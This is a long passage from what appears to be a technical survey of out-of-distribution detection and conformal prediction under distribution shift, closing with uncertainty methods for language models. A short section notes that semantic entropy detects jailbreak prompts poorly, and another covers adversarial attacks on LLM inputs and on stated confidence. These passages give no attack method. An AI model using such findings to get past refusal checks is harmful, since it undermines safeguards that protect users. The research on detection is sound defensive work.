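For the first row, suppose again that ordinary photographs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, except for one gap that is too narrow for the training set to reveal. All OOD photographs fall at a single point in that gap. If the learner accepts a share p of the ordinary photographs, and the gap could be anywhere, it also accepts the OOD point with probability p. Its expected error is

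αp + (1 − α)(1 − p),

where the first term counts accepted OOD photographs and the second counts rejected ordinary ones. This is a weighted average of α and 1 − α, so it is never below the smaller of the two. With 10% OOD photographs, the learner is wrong at least 10% of the time, and it could achieve that by accepting everything. A larger training set doesn't help, because the gap can always be narrower. (Garov and Chaudhuri's own bound is slightly weaker, α(1 − α), or 9% in this case.) The example also disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because rules that accept everything except one point have a VC dimension of only 1.

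A minimum distance removes such gaps. Suppose ordinary numbers lie between 0 and 10, and every OOD number is more than 1 away from all of them. The learner accepts anything within 1 of a training photograph, so it never accepts an OOD one. Dividing the range into ten segments of length 1 gives a bound on its false alarms, because the learner can reject an ordinary photograph only if no training photograph falls in the same segment. If a segment holds a share s of ordinary photographs, the probability that a new one falls in it and none of the n training photographs do is s(1 − s)ⁿ. With n = 1,000 this is never above 0.037%, so the false alarm rate across all ten segments is at most 0.37% on average.

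Smoothness works similarly. Suppose ordinary numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the density of OOD photographs changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. This excludes the earlier example, where all OOD photographs fell at one point. The learner cuts the range into segments of length 0.01 and accepts those that contain a training photograph. The OOD density is zero at each training photograph, so it is at most 0.01 anywhere in an accepted segment. Since the accepted segments have a total length of at most 1, the learner accepts at most 1% of OOD photographs. With 10,000 training photographs, the average false alarm rate is again at most 0.37%.

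If ordinary photographs fill a convex region, anything between two of them is also ordinary, so the learner can accept the smallest convex region that contains its training photographs. This can fail badly even with two features. Suppose the ordinary region is a disc, with 99% of ordinary photographs exactly on its edge and 1% inside. The accepted region is then a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. A new photograph from the edge almost never lands exactly on a corner, so the false alarm rate is at least 99% however many photographs the learner collects. If the ordinary photographs have a density, this failure disappears as the training set grows, because a thin enough strip along the edge holds almost no photographs. But the density can be so concentrated near the edge that no single training set size is enough for every such density.

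The positive results are also weaker than they look, because the number of segments grows exponentially with the number of features. Dividing each of 20 features into ten parts gives 10^20 segments, and images usually have hundreds of features. A detector is practical only if ordinary photographs occupy a small part of that space.

### Unclear labels, unusual features and foreign inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution, but confidence and energy measure how clearly the classifier prefers one label, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. Training does not ensure that either measurement is a reliable guide to where the input came from. For example, if a network learns only what separates cars from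 trucks, a dog can have the features of a truck.

To show this, they trained a network on the plane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. The dogs, which it had never seen, had almost the same features as the cats, because nothing in training had required the network to tell cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

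Larger networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ordinary images from OOD ones using the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. They then tested it on new images from the same two sources. Real detectors don't have such OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle's remaining error estimates how much information the features lack. On the hardest OOD images, even the oracle made substantial errors. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear detector could do better than their linear oracle.

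In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much worse a detector performs when the features that matter are not known. They compressed the features to between 32 and 256 dimensions, using ordinary and OOD images together, and kept the number of dimensions that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the useful dimensions differed between kinds of OOD image. The 32 dimensions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes, made detection of textures and nature photographs worse.

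A network's confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the label uncertain although the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ordinary data, confidence distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks have also been as confident about pictures of stripes as about ordinary images. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

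Features learned without labels can fail for a related reason. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) consider images with two independent aspects, such as the weather and the kind of sign. If the training task depends only on the weather, a network that keeps only the information the task requires will discard everything about the sign. No detector using its features can detect a new kind of sign. Real networks usually keep more than the minimum, which may help explain DINOv3's good results. Still, features that work well for one choice of classes may be useless for another.

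### Larger models, ensembles and known outliers

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies and found that larger networks help, but slowly. Even with the largest network they compared, a version of DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did clearly worse. Across 54 models, those that were more accurate on ImageNet generally detected OOD images better too. Detection improved sharply among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but these models had already seen the "unfamiliar" classes, because the ImageNet-OOD images were taken from that larger collection.

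Ensembles and Bayesian methods rely on disagreement between plausible networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. As ordinary training data accumulate, fewer networks remain plausible and they disagree less, even on objects absent from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise planes, dogs and trucks, and found that its OOD detection got worse with more training images. This is a serious objection to treating disagreement as a measure of novelty, but ensembles may still help when data are limited, as they did in the experiments described earlier.

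Outlier exposure provides examples of only some kinds of unfamiliar input. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most of the OOD datasets but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes, because training the network to be uncertain about strange images made it worse at classifying slightly strange ones. A car trained this way to reject irrelevant images could therefore misread more stop signs in fog.

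Adding an "other" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Why a good model of ordinary images can be a poor detector

The best possible score for detecting OOD images is the ratio of an image's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the training distribution. Ordinary photographs determine only the second probability. A generative model seems better suited to the task because it learns this second probability, but the natural rule of rejecting improbable images leaves out the first.

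Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD numbers drawn from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Under an accurate model of the ordinary numbers, a number is less likely the further it is from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Under a very inaccurate model whose mean is far below 0, larger numbers are less likely, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. If the OOD numbers had a mean of −2 instead, the inaccurate model's AUROC would be 0.079. The accurate model is therefore safer when nobody knows where the OOD numbers will lie, but making a model more accurate does not necessarily improve detection.

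Probability density also depends on how one describes the data. Suppose the system replaces each number with the share of ordinary photographs that have a lower number. Ordinary photographs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have the same density and a density threshold can no longer single out any of them. The photographs have not changed, and neither has the ratio between the two densities.

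Experiments show similar conflicts. Li and colleagues trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. As the models got better at describing faces, detection first improved and then got worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at detecting nature photographs but failed on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy copies, though it had never trained on them, so its reconstruction error did little to identify them as unfamiliar.

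### Do real inputs behave this badly?

Defenders of such detectors can reply that the theorems describe the worst case, and that unfamiliar road signs, for example, are not chosen to fall into gaps in the training photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed because real data satisfy something like a minimum distance, and that average-case analysis might explain more of this success. They also mention using unlabelled test batches, which is how Rejectron avoids the problem.

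This reply is plausible for a photograph of lunch but much less so for a foreign sign. The relevant distance is also between features, and the dogs show that a network can give two clearly different animals similar features. Better features can restore the distance, as DINOv3's results suggest. But a company can't check the assumption using ordinary photographs alone, because the assumption concerns inputs the company doesn't have.

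Another reply is that a detector should be judged by the errors it prevents. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that some OOD inputs are easy to classify, especially those that resemble many training examples and lie far from any class boundary. One of Li and colleagues' own tests supports this. They gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary pairs also accepted about 95% of the new ones. But the new pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so accepting them is harmful only if the model answers wrongly.

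This defence doesn't cover inputs from new classes, where every available label is wrong. Li and colleagues agree that a system should read a foggy sign instead of rejecting it, and they recommend deciding in advance whether the aim is to cope with altered inputs or to detect new classes. For the road-sign classifier, unusual features justify rejection only if they accompany wrong answers.

### Benchmarks with the wrong images

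Some reported failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. The NINCO paper found that in some widely used OOD collections, more than half the images showed objects from the ordinary classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. *COSTARR* (2025) excluded collections with more than 20% of such images from its main comparison. In photographs from a collection of places that one detector accepted and another rejected, it found objects that also appeared in the training data. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya et al., 2025) found the same problem in a benchmark for object detectors, whose OOD images contained both labelled and unlabelled objects from the ordinary categories.

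*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a detector tested on scanned documents scored an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The OOD class consisted of memos, chosen because they resemble the other documents. But the network had also been trained on memos, and the detector's sample of ordinary documents included them, so the detector rated memos as more ordinary than the ordinary test documents. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. Plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

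Balachandran proposes a quick check for this mistake. If a classifier trained with labels can separate the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, while every detector without labels has an AUROC below 0.65, the class may have leaked into the training data. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Across 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair. So this kind of leak does not explain the poor results on standard benchmarks. After the correction, the classifier with labels also still outperformed the detectors without them, which supports Li and colleagues' main argument.

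Benchmarks can also make detectors look better than they are. Ordinary and OOD images often come from different collections, so a detector may be responding to differences in cameras, cropping or image quality. Yang and colleagues avoid this by choosing ordinary and OOD classes at random from a single data set.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports OOD images in ImageNet itself. Annotators reviewed 2,597 test images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the thousand classes. They confirmed that 655 belonged to none of the classes, such as a photo of a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did belong to one of the classes. The remaining 980 were too unclear to decide, so people also often find it hard to tell whether an image is OOD.

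Every combination of classifier and detector tested accepted at least 51% of the 655 images when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Among classifiers trained with ImageNet labels, the lowest rate was 64%, from a DINOv3 model. These images are unusually hard, because each had already misled the people who built ImageNet. A typical unfamiliar object on the road would probably be easier to detect, but the result shows that a detector with a high average AUROC can still accept more than half of a difficult set of unfamiliar images.

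### A test on objects chosen later

Experiments can't overturn the impossibility theorems, so the open question is how often real inputs satisfy the favourable assumptions. To find out, a company could freeze its detector and threshold, then have other people photograph many kinds of unfamiliar object with the same cameras on the same roads. They would check that none of the objects belonged to the forty classes and report the miss rate separately for each kind. Otherwise, good results on hundreds of easy photos, such as those of lunches, could hide a failure on foreign signs. Low miss rates on nearly every kind, over several rounds with new objects, would be strong evidence that a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs without examples of them.

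If the detector failed, an oracle like Li and colleagues', a classifier trained on the same features from both kinds of photograph, would help to explain why. If the oracle also fails, the network has not kept the necessary information, and a better network might. If it succeeds, the information is there but the detector can't pick it out without examples, as Li and colleagues argue. The company should also count the wrong labels that the detector lets through on altered signs from the forty known classes, because rejecting a foggy sign that the sign classifier would have read correctly only adds a handover.

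## Do prediction sets keep their coverage on corrupted and shifted data?

Split conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when new photographs differ from the calibration ones, for example because of fog, a new camera or a different city. Defenders say that suitably adjusting the threshold can restore coverage. Critics reply that each such adjustment assumes some knowledge of the shift, which a company usually lacks.

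### Measured coverage

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, used half of ImageNet's validation images to choose thresholds for 90% coverage, then applied those thresholds unchanged to other image collections. They compared several kinds of prediction set. The simplest contains every label whose probability is above a cut-off, as in the road-sign example. Another, APS (adaptive prediction sets), adds labels in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches a threshold.

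The table shows coverage and the average number of labels per set. The corruption rows average over five levels of severity, and the last two collections contain only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

| Test images | ResNet-50, cut-off | ResNet-50, APS | Vision transformer, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 90%, 2.1 labels | 90%, 9.1 labels | 90%, 1.19 labels |
| Changed brightness | 83%, 2.5 | 90%, 28 | 86%, 1.22 |
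| Motion blur | 53%, 3.1 | 86%, 118 | 72%, 1.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 49%, 2.9 | 82%, 115 | 73%, 1.16 |
| Changed contrast | 51%, 2.7 | 88%, 178 | 68%, 1.04 |
| Drawings and cartoons | 50%, 3.4 | 71%, 27 | 58%, 0.95 |
| Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong | 3%, 3.1 | 20%, 16 | 49%, 1.20 |

For ResNet-50 with a cut-off, coverage fell from 81% at the mildest level of contrast change to 7% at the most severe. Coverage was only 81% even on ImageNet-V2, a new test set intended to match the original.

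Some natural shifts reduce coverage less. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports coverage of 84% on images from wildlife cameras in new places, 84% on microscope images of cells and 87% on satellite images, again with a 90% target.

### Do the sets grow on strange inputs?

Prediction sets based on a cut-off don't always grow when the classifier does poorly. In the table, the vision transformer's sets for drawings are smaller than its sets for ordinary photographs, although they miss the true label more than four times as often. A system therefore can't rely on set size to decide which images to reject, which makes the loss of coverage matter more.

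A prediction set with a probability cut-off of 0.15 can contain at most six labels, and it can be empty when fog spreads the probability over many signs, as in the earlier example.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, found the same with a different score, the gap between a label's logit and the highest competing logit. They set a coverage target of 80%, changed the contrast, brightness and position of test images, and added noise. The last column of the table shows how many labels the sets needed to contain when calibration used labelled images with the same damage.

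| Data and strength of the shift | Coverage of ordinary sets | Labels in ordinary sets | Labels needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.7 | 72% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Handwritten digits, 2.0 | 24% | 0.41 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% | 4.52 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% | 5.01 | 17.05 |

APS sets do grow, because it takes more labels to reach the required total when the probabilities are spread out. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) reports that, with large pretrained models, APS kept its coverage on harder versions of ImageNet by adding labels, while RAPS, a variant that penalises large sets, kept its sets small and lost coverage. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), sets that account for the model's lack of knowledge grew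 as noise increased, even when calibrated only on clean images. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports larger sets for less reliable images on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, with 90% coverage overall.

So with some scores, a large set can warn that an image is strange. But set size is computed from the classifier's probabilities, so an input that makes the classifier confident and wrong gets a small set and no warning. These studies also report average sizes, which don't show how many strange images a size limit would miss at a given false alarm rate.

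### When the true class is not among the labels

Coverage is meaningless for a photograph of lunch, which has no correct label. If 5% of photographs show something other than a sign, prediction sets made of sign labels can cover at most 95% of all photographs. We can leave the photographs without signs out of the calculation, but then a coverage of 90% applies only to photographs of signs. The repairs below don't help with missing classes, because they only change which of the forty labels go into the set.

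### Why every repair needs an assumption

If sets covered the true label with 90% probability for each individual photograph, no change in the mix of photographs could reduce coverage below 90%. But no method can guarantee this for every distribution without returning nearly all the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss this impossibility for continuous inputs.

Suppose a method has the guarantee, and consider a group of similar photographs, say of stop signs, so rare that a sample of 999 labelled photographs almost certainly contains none of them. Now imagine a second world that differs only in that the correct label for these photographs is "yield". The guarantee applies there too, so the prediction sets for these photographs must contain "yield" with 90% probability. The method almost always receives the same data in both worlds, so it must include "yield" almost as often in the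 real one. The same argument holds for each of the forty labels and for almost any group of photographs, so the average set must contain about 36 labels.

Prediction sets can keep their coverage within each of a few large groups if each group is calibrated separately. The company can calibrate separately on clear and foggy photographs, which gives 90% coverage for each group and therefore for any mix of the two. To do this, it must be able to tell which group a new photograph belongs to, and the fog in new photographs must resemble the fog in the calibration photographs.

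### Reweighting the calibration photographs

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the standard correction in 2019. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of photographs changes but the probability of each label for a given photograph does not. Let the likelihood ratio w(x) be how many times more common photograph x is in the new conditions than in the calibration data. For a new photograph x, let W = w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x). Calibration score i gets the weight w(Xᵢ)/W, and the threshold is the smallest q for which the scores up to q have a total weight of at least 1 − α, which is the ordinary rule when the weights are equal.

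In the earlier winter example, 25% of photographs are foggy, compared with 5% in the calibration data. The ordinary sets cover 92% of clear signs and 50% of foggy ones, so their overall coverage falls to 81.5%. Counting each foggy calibration photograph 5 times (25/5) and each clear one 0.79 times (75/95) raises the threshold enough to restore 90% coverage.

The new photograph's weight, w(x)/W, is not attached to any calibration score, so the set must contain every label when this weight exceeds α (*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, 2022). With 999 calibration photographs whose ratios average 1, and α = 0.1, this happens when the new photograph is of a kind more than 111 times as common as it was in the calibration data. A kind of photograph that could not occur in the calibration data has an infinite ratio, so it also gets all forty labels.

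That would make a good alarm if the company knew the ratio, but the company has to estimate it from unlabelled photographs, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. Weighting also complicates the batch tests described earlier. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that weighted p-values may lack the kind of dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg proof requires. The assumption itself can also fail, because damage to the images can change the probability of a label given the image, as Siahkali and colleagues point out. For example, a blurred "80" may look just like a clear "50" that the classifier has seen before. Reweighting is then not enough in general, even with the exact ratio.

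### Bounding the loss by a distance

Barber and colleagues (2023) instead accept some loss and bound it. Their method gives each calibration photograph a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, for example with larger weights for recent photographs. If the photographs are independent, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration photograph i and the new one.

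Suppose a lens slowly gets dirtier, so that each photograph adds at most 0.0001 to the distance. With equal weights on the last 999 photographs, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 10 percentage points. Using only the last 199 reduces this to 2 points, though coverage then varies more depending on which photographs are drawn. The bound is useful for gradual change, but after a sudden move to unfamiliar weather the distances may be close to 1, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee. Kasa and colleagues add that in practice it is generally unclear how to choose the weights.

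### Guarding against every shift of a given size

A third repair chooses a distance and protects against all distributions within it. Cauchois and colleagues do this for f-divergences, a family of measures that compare how common each input is under two distributions. One member is the chi-square divergence, the average of (w(x) − 1)² over the calibration distribution. If a set has coverage b under that distribution, its coverage under any distribution with a chi-square divergence of at most ρ is at least

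b − √(ρb(1 − b)).

The winter shift has a divergence of 0.05 × 4² + 0.95 × 0.21² = 0.84. To guarantee 90% coverage under every shift of that size, the company must calibrate at about 99%. Reweighting requires a lower calibration level because it uses the direction of the shift as well as its size.

An f-divergence ball of this kind excludes any photograph that could not have occurred in the calibration data. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow such photographs. In their model, a shift can raise every score by up to ε and also replace a share ρ of the test inputs with anything at all. The threshold that covers every such shift is

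(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε,

apart from a small correction for the number of calibration images. The replaced inputs can cost at most ρ of coverage, which the higher quantile makes up for, and adding ε offsets the rise in the remaining scores.

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the company would take the 92nd percentile. If the score is minus the logarithm of a label's probability, adding ε = 0.5 then multiplies the probability cut-off by 0.61, for example lowering it from 0.15 to 0.09. If ρ is α or more, the replaced inputs alone can account for all the allowed errors, so the sets must contain every label. The winter shift has ρ = 20% if it is treated as pure replacement, so this guarantee would be useless for it at a 90% target.

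Aolaritei and colleagues found values of ε and ρ that gave 90% coverage on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, with about 7 of 182 labels per set. They found these values by measuring coverage on labelled test images, and they leave choosing them automatically to future work. In their simulated tests, the proven limit on how far noise could move the scores was too loose to be useful, so they used a smaller value that worked in practice.

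*Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) instead measures the distance from the nearest mixture of several training distributions. This would help a company with data from many cities, since a new city may resemble a mixture of old ones. The method still requires a limit on the remaining distance.

### Calibrating on attacked images

When the shift is an attack, the company can attack its own calibration photographs. If it uses the same method and strength as the attacker, the calibration and test photographs are exchangeable again and the ordinary guarantee applies. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies attacks whose strengths differ. A stronger calibration attack raises the threshold, which increases coverage but can enlarge the sets.

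Since the company doesn't know the attacker's strength, it aims to keep coverage within a band, such as 88% to 92%. If each extra 1/255 of attack strength lowers coverage by one percentage point, coverage stays in that band over a range of attack strengths 4/255 wide. In the theory, which is for small attacks, a stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards without widening it. In the experiments, the range also widened.

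The tests used FGSM, a single-step attack. A stronger attack within the same radius can raise scores more than the calibration attack did. The worst-case bounds behind robust prediction sets avoid this problem but make the sets larger.

### Estimating the shift from unlabelled images

Several recent methods estimate a correction from the classifier's behaviour on the new images. Kasa and colleagues multiply every probability by a factor that grows with the entropy of the predictions on the test images, then apply the old cut-off. Their stronger version, EACP, also updates the network during testing to make its predictions less uncertain. The method does not guarantee coverage. With ResNet-50 and a 90% target, EACP's coverage stayed between 84% and 93% on four kinds of corruption at all five severities. Coverage was 80% on drawings, up from 50%, but 30% on the photographs chosen to fool that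 network.

Siahkali and colleagues calibrate on the new images, treating the classifier's predictions as the true labels. The plain form of this method does not work, because the predicted label always has the lowest score and the threshold therefore never rises far enough to admit a second label. With an 80% target, the sets contain 0.8 labels on average under any shift. Their second method raises the threshold by replacing the prediction with a random label whenever the classifier is uncertain. They prove that its coverage is never lower than the plain form's, but not that it reaches the target.

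On CIFAR-10 with a shift of 0.9, the improved method's prediction sets had 91% coverage and averaged 3.8 labels, although 2.3 would have been enough for the 80% target. On the most damaged digits, coverage was only 53%. On corrupted ImageNet images with a 90% target, the method had 99% coverage with an average of 508 of the 1,000 labels, while calibrating on labelled corrupted images needed an average of 145.

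### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021) drop all assumptions about the shift, but their method must learn the true label after each prediction. It runs conformal prediction at an error level aₜ that changes from round to round:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last set lacked the true label and 0 if not, and g is the step size. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001.

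Adding up the changes over T rounds shows that the average error minus α equals (a₁ − aₜ₊₁)/(Tg), with t = T. The level can't go below −g, because at zero or less the set contains every label and can't be wrong. Nor can it exceed 1 + g, because at 1 or more the set is empty and must be wrong. The average error therefore differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g)/(Tg).

For T = 10,000, g = 0.01 and a₁ = 0.1, this is 0.91/100, or about 0.9 percentage points. (A photograph of lunch breaks the proof, because even the full set of forty labels is then wrong.)

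This average can hold even when errors cluster. Suppose the first 900 sets are all correct, which raises the level from 0.1 to 1. The next 112 sets can then all be wrong before the level falls to zero. The error rate over the 1,012 rounds is 11%, close to the target, but all the errors could come in a single afternoon of fog. The same argument limits the error rate over any 1,000 rounds only to about 20%, and it gives no useful limit over 100 rounds. A larger g shortens the bad stretches but makes the set sizes vary more.

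*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) therefore measures coverage over stretches of 100 images. The coverage of its method, SAOCP, stayed closer to 90% than that of most competing methods as the corruption changed. SAOCP did less well when Kasa and colleagues switched suddenly between the mildest and most severe ImageNet corruptions while also varying the corruption type. The table includes FACI, a later version of the Gibbs-Candès rule that combines several step sizes.

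| Method | Needs true labels during use | Average coverage | Labels per set | Largest gap from 90% over 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | No | 59% | 2.8 | 71 points |
| FACI | Yes | 90% | 142 | 9 points |
| SAOCP | Yes | 78% | 139 | 28 points |
| EACP | No | 86% | 23 | 28 points |

FACI maintained its target coverage even over short stretches, but with 142 labels per set. It would suit tasks where the correct answer soon becomes available, such as forecasting tomorrow's traffic, better than road-sign recognition in cars, where the correct label is rarely available afterwards.

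### Comparing repairs with fresh labels

The critics are right about the general question, because the impossibility result shows that no repair can work for every shift. It is still unknown whether the shifts that occur in practice are regular enough for a repair to work without labels from the new conditions. Researchers could test this by fixing a method and all its settings, including any radius or step size, before collecting photographs from many new cities, cameras and kinds of weather. They would then report coverage and set size separately for each condition, so that excess coverage in one could not hide a shortfall in another.

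The obvious alternative is to label some of the new photographs. With 99 labelled photographs from a foggy road, ordinary split conformal prediction again has 90% coverage on average for that road, without estimating the shift. If a repair without labels matched this coverage in nearly every condition, with sets about as small, the defenders would be right in practice. One of the 2026 methods is still far from that, with sets of 508 labels against 145 on corrupted ImageNet images and 53% coverage on damaged digits.

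## Do the methods work for language models?

A language model that sorts emails into "phishing" and "legitimate" is a classifier, so the earlier methods apply to it directly. But most language models write free text, which breaks several assumptions behind the proofs. Free text has no fixed list of answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris, on the Seine" both name the French capital, and nobody can list every other correct phrasing. Texts also have no natural distance between them, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. People keep asking about new events, so calibration questions go out of date. Attackers can also write entirely new prompts instead of slightly altering old ones.

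### Disagreement between sampled answers

A language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers. If the answers disagree, the model may be guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording. In a typical set-up, described in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the model answers each question five times, and two answers go into the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these groups.

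If four of five answers name Paris in different words and the fifth names Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.50. It is 0 if all five name Paris and 1.61 if they name five different cities.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it every time. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out, five wrong answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, so the score marks them as reliable. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92. Semantic entropy therefore helps on unfamiliar questions only if the model's ignorance makes its answers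 vary.

Long answers are also a problem, because five summaries that each differ in one detail can end up in five groups, with the same entropy as five unrelated texts. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) therefore uses the similarity between each pair of answers.

The evidence on manipulated inputs is mixed, and most of it concerns related scores. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) tests attacks that alter a question before it reaches the model. The model's word probabilities showed more uncertainty when an attack produced a wrong answer than when it failed, so they could help flag successful attacks. Asking the model how confident it is works less well. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that models rarely state low confidence, and that attacks widen the gap between stated confidence and word probabilities.

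Semantic entropy has also worked poorly for detecting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to produce content it should refuse. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an automated research project that began with the idea that jailbreaks would make a model's answers inconsistent. The project then turned to explaining why the score failed, and its main hypothesis was that many of the missed jailbreaks each got nearly identical answers when the model was asked repeatedly.

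### Abstaining when the answers disagree

Conformal abstention turns such a score into a rule with a guarantee. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), the model gives its most probable answer, then samples ten more. The score is the number of samples that the model itself judges to agree with the first answer. If the score is below a threshold λ, the system says "I don't know".

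Conformal risk control, which also sets the threshold in ProxC, chooses λ. An error here means a wrong answer, so abstaining never counts as one.

Suppose there are 199 calibration questions and the target is 5%, which allows nine errors because (1 + 9)/200 is 5%. Requiring seven matching samples leaves 12 errors, and requiring eight leaves nine, so λ is 8. If the system then answers 120 of the 199 questions, 7.5% of its answers are wrong. The 5% guarantee still holds because it limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declined.

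Calibration also requires someone to decide which answers are wrong. For a data set with long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the language model compare each answer with the reference answer. They adjusted this judge on 100 hand-checked examples, and it still made four mistakes. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, which would turn a 5% bound into a 10% bound.

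Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to bound the error rate among the answers the system gives. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and the system answers half of all questions while keeping 75% of the right answers. Then 90% of the answers it gives are right (0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5). But the proof uses shares measured on the calibration set in place of the true rates. With 100 calibration questions, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the bound needs an extra allowance for sampling error. In tests on six data sets, 75% of the answers given were right on average.

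Both methods assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops this assumption by adjusting the rule after each round, but needs continual feedback on the answers.

### Removing uncertain claims

A long answer can be mostly right, so rejecting all of it discards correct information. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split each answer into separate claims and remove the uncertain ones. One way to score a claim is to sample five more answers and count how many contain it.

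The paper gives the example of an answer that wrongly says Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho. Suppose "was the 16th president" appears in all five samples, "led the Union in the Civil War" in four and "born in Idaho" in two. Keeping only claims that appear in at least three samples removes the false one, so this answer needs a threshold of 3.

To set one threshold for new questions, the method finds the lowest safe threshold for each calibration answer and picks one of these by the usual conformal rank. With 49 calibration answers and an 80% target, it picks the 40th smallest. With probability at least 80%, a new answer's safe threshold is no higher than this, and when that holds, every claim the system keeps is true.

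Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 GPT-4 answers by hand for each of three data sets. Filtering raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On questions from a search engine, it raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth of the claims.

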